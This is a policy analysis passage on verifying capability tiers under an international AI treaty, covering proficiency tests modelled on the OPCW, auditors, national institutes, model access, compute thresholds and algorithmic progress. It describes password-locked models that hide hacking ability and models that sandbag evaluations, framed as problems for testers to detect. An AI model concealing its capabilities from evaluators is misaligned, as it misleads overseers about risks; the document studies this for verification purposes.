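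A laboratory earns approval through proficiency tests. About twice a year, the OPCW sends out samples containing chemicals that only the organisers know, and each laboratory has 15 days to identify them and show its evidence. Volunteer laboratories prepare the samples and grade the reports. A newcomer needs top or near-top grades in three tests in a row, and an approved laboratory must keep passing every year or lose its status. A laboratory fails the test if it reports a relevant chemical that isn't in the sample. In a real case, such an error could lead to a false accusation that a country broke the treaty.

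In real cases the OPCW also includes control samples, whose contents it knows, to check the laboratories' work. One of them led to a diplomatic dispute in 2018, after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Russia's foreign minister claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, an incapacitating agent. The OPCW answered that the laboratory had found a precursor of BZ, in a control sample the OPCW had prepared. An AI treaty could avoid this kind of dispute by requiring that a description of the controls be sealed before testing starts and opened once the results are in.

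### A proficiency test for AI laboratories

To test a laboratory, an organiser can measure a model's ability to solve hacking tasks, then train the model to show that ability only when the prompt contains a secret password. Without the password, the model behaves like a weaker one. Researchers call this password-locking. A laboratory that doesn't have the password must bring out the ability some other way, for example with further training. This is not quite the same as a chemist adding a known amount of poison to water, because a test result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

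Suppose the treaty's secretariat sends every laboratory four models under code names and gives the laboratories 30 days to estimate what share of a pool of hacking tasks each model can solve.

| Model | What the organiser knows | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Solves 35 percent | Basic competence |
| Locked | Solves 60 percent with the password, 10 percent without | Elicitation |
| Weak | Solves 10 percent and has nothing to hide | False findings |
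| Copy of the ordinary model under another name | Solves 35 percent | Whether the laboratory gets the same result twice |

A laboratory that only asks the models to do the tasks can't tell the locked model from the weak one. The weak model also makes it possible to detect when testers have done too much further training, because enough of it would teach the model to hack instead of revealing what it already knew. The protocol would have to cap that training.

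Organisers of proficiency tests in other fields often grade with a z-score, which compares a laboratory's error with the error that chance would explain. With *n* tasks, it would be

> z = (laboratory's rate − known rate) / √(known rate × (1 − known rate) / n)

The usual convention accepts scores between −2 and 2 and fails those beyond 3 in either direction. For the locked model and 100 tasks, the denominator is 0.049. A laboratory that reports 52 percent scores −1.6 and passes, while one that reports 41 percent scores −3.9 and fails because it brought out only part of the model's ability. Scores between 2 and 3 in either direction need further review, because a good laboratory has about a 5 percent chance of falling outside the accepted range on each model, and nearly a 20 percent chance of doing so at least once across four models.

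A laboratory that reports 72 percent gets a score of 2.4. It may have counted cheating as success, or it may have found a better harness than the organiser's, which would mean the "known" rate was too low. The organiser has to read the transcripts to find out which, a problem chemists rarely have.

Passing the test would be a minimum qualification, because a lock that engineers installed on purpose may be easier to remove than the obstacles in a new model. For weapons tiers, the organiser could not hide real weapons knowledge in a model and send it to twenty laboratories. It could instead send them the records of a finished uplift trial that used harmless organisms, and compare how they grade those records.

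### Developers and private auditors

Developers know their own models best and already test them. They also have the most to lose from a high tier, so a rival government would not accept their word without an outside check.

The United States has started to build a voluntary system for auditing AI companies. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists internal controls over areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, an internal team that checks the controls, and independent outside review. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI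 accord on Thursday*. An auditor of this kind examines whether a company's controls work, so another country could not learn from a clean audit how capable the company's model is.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out that developers can limit these evaluators' access and disregard their findings. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to avoid unwelcome results, even if the company never pressures them.

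A treaty secretariat could fix part of this by licensing auditors, collecting a fee from each developer and assigning the auditor itself, so that no company chose or paid its own examiner. EU law already has a usable test of independence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows the Commission to appoint experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. Banning everyone who has them would be difficult while so many skilled testers have learned the trade by working for developers.

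### National institutes

A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees and can handle secret material, but its weakness is that it belongs to a government. The American centre illustrates this, as its position has changed a lot in one year.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department, assesses the safety of new models. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation after an executive order of 29 September. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order did not change the statutory definition of AI.

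CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, left after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, would stand in. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

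Some people quoted in that report fear that politics will alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it money and influence. For a treaty, the risk of political interference matters more, because Beijing would treat a finding from an office that answers to the White House as an American government position, however good the science. A law could give the centre a more secure legal basis, and a House committee advanced a bill in June to write it into statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

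National institutes could still certify models under mutual recognition, where each government accepts the others' results. ILAC, the accreditation association, runs such an arrangement for ordinary laboratories. Its members examine one another's work so that a customer in one country can rely on a test report from another. This could work for AI among allies once a proficiency test existed. Between rivals, an institute could put little effort into testing its own country's model. A proficiency test measures how well a laboratory performs when it is trying to pass, so it can't show how the laboratory would test a model that its government wanted to score low.

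### International bodies

The international network of institutes, which Britain coordinates, already has experience of joint testing, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. But the network has no power to demand a model for testing, China is not a member, and some of its institutes have much more testing experience than others. The network would be a natural place to develop the first proficiency test, provided that outsiders could also take the test.

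Unlike the network, the EU's AI Office can order a provider to give it access to a model. The July regulation lets the Commission draw on a standing list of outside experts or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. If a provider objects that an expert isn't independent, the Commission can end the appointment. These powers apply to models on the EU market. The United States would be very unlikely to accept European officials as judges of American models under a world treaty, and China has no more reason to accept them as judges of Chinese models.

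A new treaty body could start with almost no laboratories of its own. National laboratories do much of the OPCW's difficult analysis, so it needs only around 500 staff and roughly €80 million a year, a budget of about the same order as that of Britain's institute. An AI secretariat could likewise organise the proficiency tests, keep the list of approved laboratories and assign at least two to each model. It would still need enough good engineers to recognise poor laboratory work, and it would be competing for them with the companies it was checking.

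| Candidate | Competence | Access | Independence | Acceptance by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer under audit | High | Complete | Weak | Very unlikely |
| Licensed private auditors | High in a few firms | Set by the licence | Good if a public body assigns and pays them | Possible if several countries have such firms |
| National institutes | Uneven | By law or agreement, mostly at home | Good towards companies, weaker towards their own government | Mostly among allies |
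| Network of institutes | That of its strongest members | None of its own | Mixed | Poor while China is outside |
| EU AI Office and experts | Partly borrowed from experts | Strong, for models on the EU market | Good towards companies | Doubtful |
| Treaty body with designated laboratories | Borrowed from national laboratories | Whatever members concede | Best if it chooses the laboratories | Best chance |

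The last option looks strongest, mainly because a rival's own scientists can take part. For each model, one laboratory could come from the home country and the second from a list that the other members had approved.

### Getting access to the model

Before any test, the certifier has to establish which version of the model it is testing. Developers keep many saved copies from one training run, and the newest may be more capable than the one they submit. The developer should compute a cryptographic hash of the declared version. The hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. The secretariat stores it and can later check a file against it without holding the weights.

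Of a model's safeguards, separate filters on requests and answers are easy to switch off, but refusals are harder to remove because the developer usually trains them into the weights. A version without refusals is a different file with a different hash, so the certifier needs both files. It also has to check that the version without refusals isn't a weaker model, which it can do by giving both versions the same ordinary tests of mathematics and programming. If the version without refusals does clearly worse, the developer has to explain why or make another.

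The weights should normally stay where they are, because copying them to a foreign laboratory would create the risk of theft that the treaty is supposed to reduce. Testers would visit the developer's data centre or work from a secure room over a dedicated connection. Under the July regulation, the European Commission can demand anything from an ordinary programming interface to the weights, the hosting infrastructure and the ability to change the model's internal state during a test. It can demand every level of access the company gives its own employees. It can also set minimum speeds, which prevents a provider from technically complying while offering a connection too slow to finish the test.

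Testing on the developer's machines exposes the test questions. A company that records them can train its next model on them, and its government can learn what worries foreign weapons experts. To prevent this, the regulation lets the Commission order the provider to turn off logging of the Commission's access. A treaty could not simply copy that rule, because a host that gives foreign testers deep access to a valuable model will want a record of what they did in case they copy something. A compromise would be an encrypted log that requires keys from both the host and the secretariat and is opened only if there is a dispute.

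Some test material is itself dangerous. A good question about making a pathogen shows what its author thinks is the hard part, so governments will not give such questions to rivals. Each testing laboratory could use its own restricted questions and report only the scores, and all of them could run a shared set of harmless laboratory tasks to compare results. Other treaty members would still have to take the restricted scores partly on trust. This is less of a problem for cyberattack tests, because two laboratories can share a practice network without revealing a real weakness in anybody's systems.

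The last step is to show that the tested model is the one in use. Inspectors could visit a data centre at short notice and compare the hash of the running weights with the stored hash. However, companies often serve a compressed copy, stored at lower precision, which has a different hash even though it is essentially the same model. They would also have to declare the hash of each copy and show how they made the copy. Inspectors could also put the same questions to the tested model and the running one and compare the probabilities of each next word, allowing for small differences between kinds of chip. These checks would not detect a second model running in a data centre that the inspectors don't know about.

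### The United States and China

A certifier that both the United States and China accepted would cover most of the leading developers. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). They had already held a first AI session within their trade talks that month (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), and they scheduled the next for November.

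Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), by the Azerbaijani agency Report, gives the same account from the official text. Bessent also said the two countries were still setting up the incident channel.

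Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough, though the Chinese statement promised more cooperation on AI. Afterwards, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on minimum guardrails without saying what they are. The other two accounts don't mention the agreement. None of the three describes a joint test, a shared protocol or access to the other side's models. The leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

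In November, an exchange of testing methods was expected, but access looked unlikely. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration again tightened China's access to advanced chips.

The American centre also has no clear Chinese counterpart. China has no publicly known central institute that tests frontier models as Britain's does. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, represents the country in exchanges with foreign safety institutes, but it is a coalition of existing universities and research bodies. China's internet regulator requires security assessments of public chatbots, but these deal largely with content. A treaty need not wait for China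 to create a single institute, because China could put forward several AI laboratories, just as it has several designated chemical laboratories under the OPCW.

The easiest joint project would be a proficiency test on a model whose weights are already public. Chinese companies have released many such models. American and Chinese laboratories could each download the same file, run the same hacking tasks and compare results without anyone opening a closed system. Both sides might withhold their best methods for bringing out a model's ability, because these are commercially valuable and would help a rival get more from its own models. They would still learn whether they could agree on a score obtained with ordinary methods.

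### When two laboratories disagree

Suppose the line for the upper cyber tier is half of a pool of tasks. The home country's laboratory reports that a model solved 44 out of 100, and the laboratory chosen by other members reports 58 out of 100. The gap is 14 points, and its standard error is

> √(0.44 × 0.56 / 100 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 100) = 0.07

A gap of two standard errors would arise by chance only about one time in twenty, so the laboratories probably did something differently. The treaty could give them 90 days to find out what it was.

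| Deadline | Step | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Day 21 | Experts from both sides read the code and transcripts | The home laboratory's harness deleted the model's notes between steps |
| Day 45 | Both teams run a joint test on 100 new tasks, with the better harness | 57 solved |
| Day 75 | A third laboratory, drawn by lot, repeats the test on 100 tasks of its own | 61 solved |
| Day 90 | The secretariat fixes the tier | Upper tier |

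The first step takes the fewest resources, and in the joint exercise of November 2024 it removed most of a similar gap in mathematics scores. It requires each side to show confidential work to the other. When the European Commission is considering a fine, EU procedure lets it show its unredacted file to a few named outside lawyers and technical experts, sometimes only on the Commission's premises. These people may not pass the contents to the company they work for, and they must report certain later jobs in the industry for three years. A treaty could let each government name a few experts on similar terms.

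The joint test doesn't settle the matter here because the home government objects that the other side's harness contains hints, so a third laboratory has to check. It should come from neither country, have passed the latest proficiency test, and receive a control model along with the disputed one. The three runs with the better harness total 176 out of 300, or 59 percent, with a range of about 53 to 64 percent. That puts the model in the upper tier even under a rule that requires proof.

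Until day 90, the model would be in the upper tier provisionally, with only the lighter duties of declaration and security. In urgent cases, the European Commission can go further and keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. A treaty might need such a power for a model about to be released publicly, since nobody can recall published weights.

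A rival could abuse provisional tiers by challenging every new model just to slow its developer down. Making the challenger pay for the third laboratory when the lower result stands would discourage some of this, though a government could easily afford a test. Allowing only one challenge per model, unless somebody produces a new method, would discourage more of it.

The treaty also has to prevent members from voting down results they dislike. If a majority had to approve each finding, a country with enough allies could keep its models off the list. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An AI treaty could similarly let the secretariat's finding stand unless three quarters of member countries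 rejected it. The chemical rule is untested, however, because no member is known to have requested a challenge inspection.

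## Joining capability tiers to compute-based lists

A certifier can't test a model that nobody has declared. Most treaty proposals would use computing power to determine which training runs, or which chips used for them, must be declared. A capability schedule would probably exist alongside a compute-based list, so drafters have to decide what happens when the two give different results for a model.

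### Why most proposals list compute

Belfield (2024) concedes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulating models by their capabilities would be more direct, but governments often learn of those capabilities only after training or even release. A developer knows the size of a training run much earlier. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, that companies typically settle the size three to four weeks before training begins.

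Inspectors can also calculate training compute in two ways and compare the answers. One is the formula given earlier, six times the parameters times the training tokens. The other uses the hardware:

> training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves, usually 20 to 60 percent. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. A run using 20,000 of them for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation would total about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues cite research showing that the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, and they recommend that developers report both. The hardware method suits a treaty better because a rival's inspectors can count chips without learning how the model works.

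Some counting rules would still cause arguments. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one. The combined model counts as 10^26 FLOP if the treaty adds up the compute, but only 10^25 if it counts just the largest component. Erben and colleagues prefer counting the largest component because it is more practical, but they acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

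Governments can track compute because so few companies make the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to verify AI treaties, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. A treaty body could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Chips already sold are harder to find. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

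Meters built into chips would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. Until then, inspectors would depend on visits, power readings and the billing records that cloud companies already keep.

### The proposed limits

Koopmanschap and Barten survey eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. The four are the compute regime of Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap co-wrote; the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. The table gives the survey's figures, and those for Scher and colleagues match the figures in the draft agreement.

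| Proposal | Training banned above | Oversight of training above | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of an existing model | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s); ban above 10^19 (about 10,000) |
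| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s); ban above 10^20 (about 100,000) |

The training compute thresholds for the bans differ by a factor of 1,000. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have been illegal under the draft by Scher and colleagues but was below every limit on training compute in the other three proposals.

Earlier proposals varied just as much. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists proposed regulatory thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Miotti co-wrote the 2023 proposal for 10^21 FLOP, and his later proposal starts oversight at 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 times as much compute. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a threshold below the most advanced models is the most cautious option but may burden developers needlessly, while a threshold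 above them would first apply to models whose abilities are hard to predict.

The level also determines how easily someone could break the rule in secret. The table shows how long facilities of different sizes would take to reach each limit, at 40 percent utilisation.

| Limit | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
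| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100s by their large cooling plants, unless the owner hides them. A facility with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. It could break a ban at 10^24 FLOP in a month, but could not realistically break one at 10^27. Enforcing a low limit therefore requires knowing where almost every chip is, while a high limit is easier to enforce but allows much more capable models.

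### Two drafts with different uses for tests

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Many existing models exceed that limit, but people could keep using them. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because it is uncertain which training runs would be dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, which would otherwise make models trained at the limit more capable.

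Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. MIRI's *Summary* explains that the developer would report its code, data and estimated compute to a technical body, and that both American and Chinese inspectors would have to agree. The body could examine the model at checkpoints and pause the run if the results were alarming. It could also authorise some specialised runs, such as those for medicine. It could test new models to decide whether the compute limits need changing, but a developer could not get permission for a run above 10^24 FLOP by showing that its last model was harmless.

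The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends, relies much more on tests. A developer whose model crossed a compute threshold would have to submit to audits. Government AI institutes would test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to pause development. The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models.

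The proposal describes compute thresholds as "a necessary if imperfect regulatory tool" and lets the institutes set the threshold and add other measures. It argues for the audits on the grounds that other high-risk industries already have them and that developers already let governments test some models. A pause would also be easier to defend if testers had found a problem. But the proposal depends on tests being good enough to find problems, and it quotes the British institute's warning that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe.

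Governments that mainly fear losing control of a future system have good reason to prefer MIRI's approach. Against weapons and cyberattacks, the conditional treaty offers a similar kind of protection while preserving far more of AI's benefits.

### Three rules for combining the lists

Suppose a treaty has a compute line at 10^25 FLOP and a capability line for cyberattack. It also has two sets of duties. The basic duties are to declare the model, protect its weights and submit it for testing. The tier duties are inspections and limits on release. A treaty could connect the lines to the duties in three ways:

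- Compute as a filter: crossing the compute line brings the basic duties, and the test result decides whether the tier duties apply.
- Either list is enough: a model that crosses either line has all the duties.
- Both lists are required: a model has no duties until it is known to have crossed both lines.

| Model | Compute as a filter | Either list is enough | Both lists are required |
|---|---|---|---|
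| Above the compute line, high test result | Basic duties from before training, tier duties after the test | All duties from before training | All duties, but only once somebody has tested it |
| Above the compute line, low test result | Basic duties until the test, then release from most of them | All duties, whatever the result | None |
| Below the compute line, high test result | None, and nobody has to test it | All duties once a test reveals the ability | None |
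| Below both lines | None | None | None |

If every large model were tested, the filter and the rule requiring both lists would impose tier duties on the same models. But only the filter obliges developers to have their models tested. Under the rule requiring both lists, a government could keep a large model free of duties by never testing it, so that rule would be a poor choice, even though countries with leading developers might like it.

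Covering every model on either list catches the most dangerous models, but it is unnecessarily strict with large models that do badly on the capability test. For example, a model that only generates video can easily exceed 10^25 FLOP, but inspectors looking for cyberattack tools would learn nothing from it. The filter, which covers only large models that also do well on the test, avoids this problem but misses small models with dangerous abilities.

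The best rule is probably the filter, with the addition that a confirmed test result above the capability line would trigger the tier's duties whatever the model's training compute. The EU similarly presumes that models above a compute threshold are covered, lets developers rebut that presumption, and can designate smaller models separately. Erben and colleagues argue that the power to designate smaller models means the compute line doesn't have to be perfect. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. A treaty secretariat could do that with public benchmark scores, without testing every small model.

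### How many models would need testing

Epoch AI counted 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and could not rule out that another 22 had also reached that threshold. It counted different versions of the same base model as one. Only two models had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26, a speculative estimate).

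Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models whose compute was known. Outsiders therefore can't reliably tell which models are above a compute threshold, and a treaty would need declarations that inspectors could check.

The number of models on compute-based lists will grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects the total compute used for AI and assumes that developers will keep dividing it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023.

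| Line | Models by the end of 2026 | Models by the end of 2028 | 90 percent range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These forecasts date from April 2025 and cover only released models. Kumar and Manning think their central figures are more likely to be too low than too high, because their data leave out less notable models. They also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run and covers every model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. That threshold would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, and the number would hardly grow.

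There seems to be no published estimate of the cost of testing them all, but the figures in earlier sections allow a rough one. Testing GPT-6 Astra in two laboratories was estimated at $260,000 per benchmark. At that rate, a full assessment using ten benchmarks would cost $2.6 million per model. If each laboratory also needed six people for two months, each model would require two person-years of work.

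| Line | New models a year, 2027–2028 | Computing cost a year | Full-time testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 44 | $114 million | 88 |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 29 | $75 million | 58 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | About 15 | $39 million | 30 |

Testing at the 10^25 FLOP threshold would cost somewhat more than the OPCW's whole budget, but still very little compared with training the models. Weaker models would be cheaper to test than Astra, while laboratory trials for a weapons tier would cost extra. Finding 88 good testers who don't work for a developer may be harder than finding the money. Governments would also have to deal with the 77 models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, and testing them all would cost about $200 million.

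Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP because they think regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the current threshold includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The higher threshold makes sense if the purpose is to learn what the newest models can do, but a treaty with fixed danger tiers would have to cover the older ones too. It could keep the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and save money by using the cheap screening tests described earlier.

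### When a large model tests low

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and two laboratories find that it solves only 20 percent of the hacking tasks, below the 50 percent threshold. The developer would reasonably expect to be released from some duties. How soon it should be released depends on why the model's score is low.

If a model scores far below what its compute would predict but only generates video, the reason is obvious and one short check is enough. If it is a general language model, the low score may be due to poor elicitation or sandbagging, so a second team should retest the model before the treaty body releases it.

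Passing the tests should also lift only some of the treaty's requirements. The developer could stop admitting inspectors and could publish the model, but its government would still have to keep the model on the register, with the hash of the tested version, and report any further training. These duties take very little work, and without them nobody could tell whether the model in use was still the one that passed.

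Deciding what should end a release is harder. A fixed expiry date, such as the one year suggested in an earlier section, is simple. But it can be too late if a new harness appears the week after a test, and too early for models that have no new tools worth testing after a year. A treaty could add a trigger based on reference models, a few well-studied models that the secretariat keeps for comparison. Whenever a promising harness appears, the secretariat would run the reference models with it, measure how much their scores improve, and add that gain to the score of every released model.

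| Released model's score | Gain on the reference models | Estimated new score | Result, with the line at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 15 points | 35 percent | Release continues |
| 38 percent | 15 points | 53 percent | Release lapses until a new test |
| 20 percent | 37 points | 57 percent | Release lapses until a new test |

The last row uses the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, which shows that a single change of harness could reopen many cases at once. The secretariat would have to test the most widely used models first. The estimates would also be rough, since a harness may help one model much more than another. The basic duties should therefore return immediately, but the tier duties should return only after the new test.

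Further training should end a release too. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for training an existing model further, a tenth of its limit for all training. A capability treaty could use a similar figure to trigger a retest, although much less training on hacking tasks might be enough to matter.

None of this works for a model whose weights are already public, since nobody can recall the copies. The treaty should therefore require a much wider gap between a model's score and the tier threshold before a developer publishes the weights, perhaps as large as the biggest gain any harness has produced on the reference models.

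### Which list should have the final word

A treaty based on compute alone would avoid most of the problems with testing, including disputes over harnesses, the need to keep test questions secret, and sandbagging by models. Inspectors would need access to chips and records but rarely to the model itself, which rival governments would find easier to accept. The rule would apply before training, and a developer could not use a mistaken test result to escape it.

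Compute is becoming a worse guide to what models can do. Erben and colleagues point out that developers now get large gains from letting models reason for longer, training them on text that other models wrote, and having them learn by playing against themselves. Under a treaty that ignored test results, inspectors would spend their time on video generators and not on smaller models that could break into power grids. Companies would also have no way to show that a large model was harmless, so they would press their governments to raise the compute limit for everyone.

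Letting capability test results override training compute solves these problems only if both high and low results are reliable, and a low result is still much weaker evidence than a high one. A treaty should therefore allow a high result to put any model in a tier, whatever its training compute. A low result should exempt a large model from inspections and limits on release, but the model should still have to be declared and retested.

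Governments that fear a loss of control during training would still want an upper compute limit that no test result could override. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre each propose 10^27 FLOP, which may already be low enough to affect current developers. Kumar and Manning cite estimates that the compute used for leading models grows four to five times a year. At that rate, a developer starting from Grok-3's estimated total would pass 10^27 FLOP within a year. An upper limit would therefore probably stop or delay training runs that companies are planning now, and governments would have to agree to that openly when they chose the number.

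## Models that reach a listed capability with little compute

Even if a treaty lets a high test result put any model in a tier, somebody has to test the model first, and a model below the compute line would arrive without a declaration. Small models can acquire a listed ability in four ways:

- Their developers may use better algorithms and data than earlier developers had.
- Developers may train them on a stronger model's outputs, a method known as distillation.
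- Developers may start from an open model and train it further.
- Users may give a finished model more computation each time they run it.

### Better algorithms and data

Suppose a hacking ability on the treaty's list takes 10^25 FLOP of training today. If the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it is

> 10^25 / r^t

The table shows this calculation for three published estimates of *r*. The last column gives the time a run would take on 16 H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation. That is the largest cluster Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, and it cost about $500,000 in 2025. Today the same run would take about 50 years on those chips.

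| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after one year | After three years | Time on 16 H100s after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 22 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 12 weeks |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 4 days |

At the fastest rate, the run would fall below even 10^22 FLOP, where the draft by Scher and colleagues starts to require approval.

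The lowest figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which uses a scaling law for loss to estimate how much smaller a model and its training data could be each year while reaching the same loss. The paper covers only pretraining, with data from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures: a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3 times a year based on the falling price of open models. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues, whose statistical model underlies Epoch AI's capability index, put the rate at about 6 times a year.

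MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figure in the table and an even higher one in its title. It uses the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on an index of general ability. For each level on the index, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The slope is the yearly improvement. The median slope is 16 times a year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgement is about 60 times. At 60 times a year, a single H100 could train the model in about a day and a half by the end of the third year, which is very hard to believe. The analyst expects about 20 times for the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

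These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The drafters of a treaty with fixed tiers need to know how fast the compute required for an existing ability falls for later developers, counting any gains they make after pretraining. MIRI's analysis comes closest to measuring this. But recent developers are more likely to have trained their models for the tests, or on text that contains the answers, which would make progress look faster on an index than it is in a hazardous ability the index doesn't cover.

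The data are also thin. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that a study needs each model's training compute, ability and release date, and that companies often keep the training compute secret. Fitting a line to a handful of models can give absurd rates of progress, in one case 30,000 times a year. Statistical models avoid this but need assumptions. One assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic showed that correcting this could make the rate up to nine times slower. Across the studies in Epoch AI's survey, the error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The survey gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Across that interval, the compute needed for the hacking ability after three years would range from 10^24 FLOP to less than 10^20.

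Epoch AI's comparison of two OpenAI models gives a lower estimate, with training efficiency improving by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on a general knowledge exam.

The bottom row of the table is also open to doubt, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, a modern design, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured progress is of this kind, yearly gains will be smaller for smaller runs, and a forecast that cuts the run by a factor of 4,000 at a constant rate overstates the reduction. But better training data, which Epoch AI thinks explains a large part of the progress, may help small developers more.

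### Distillation

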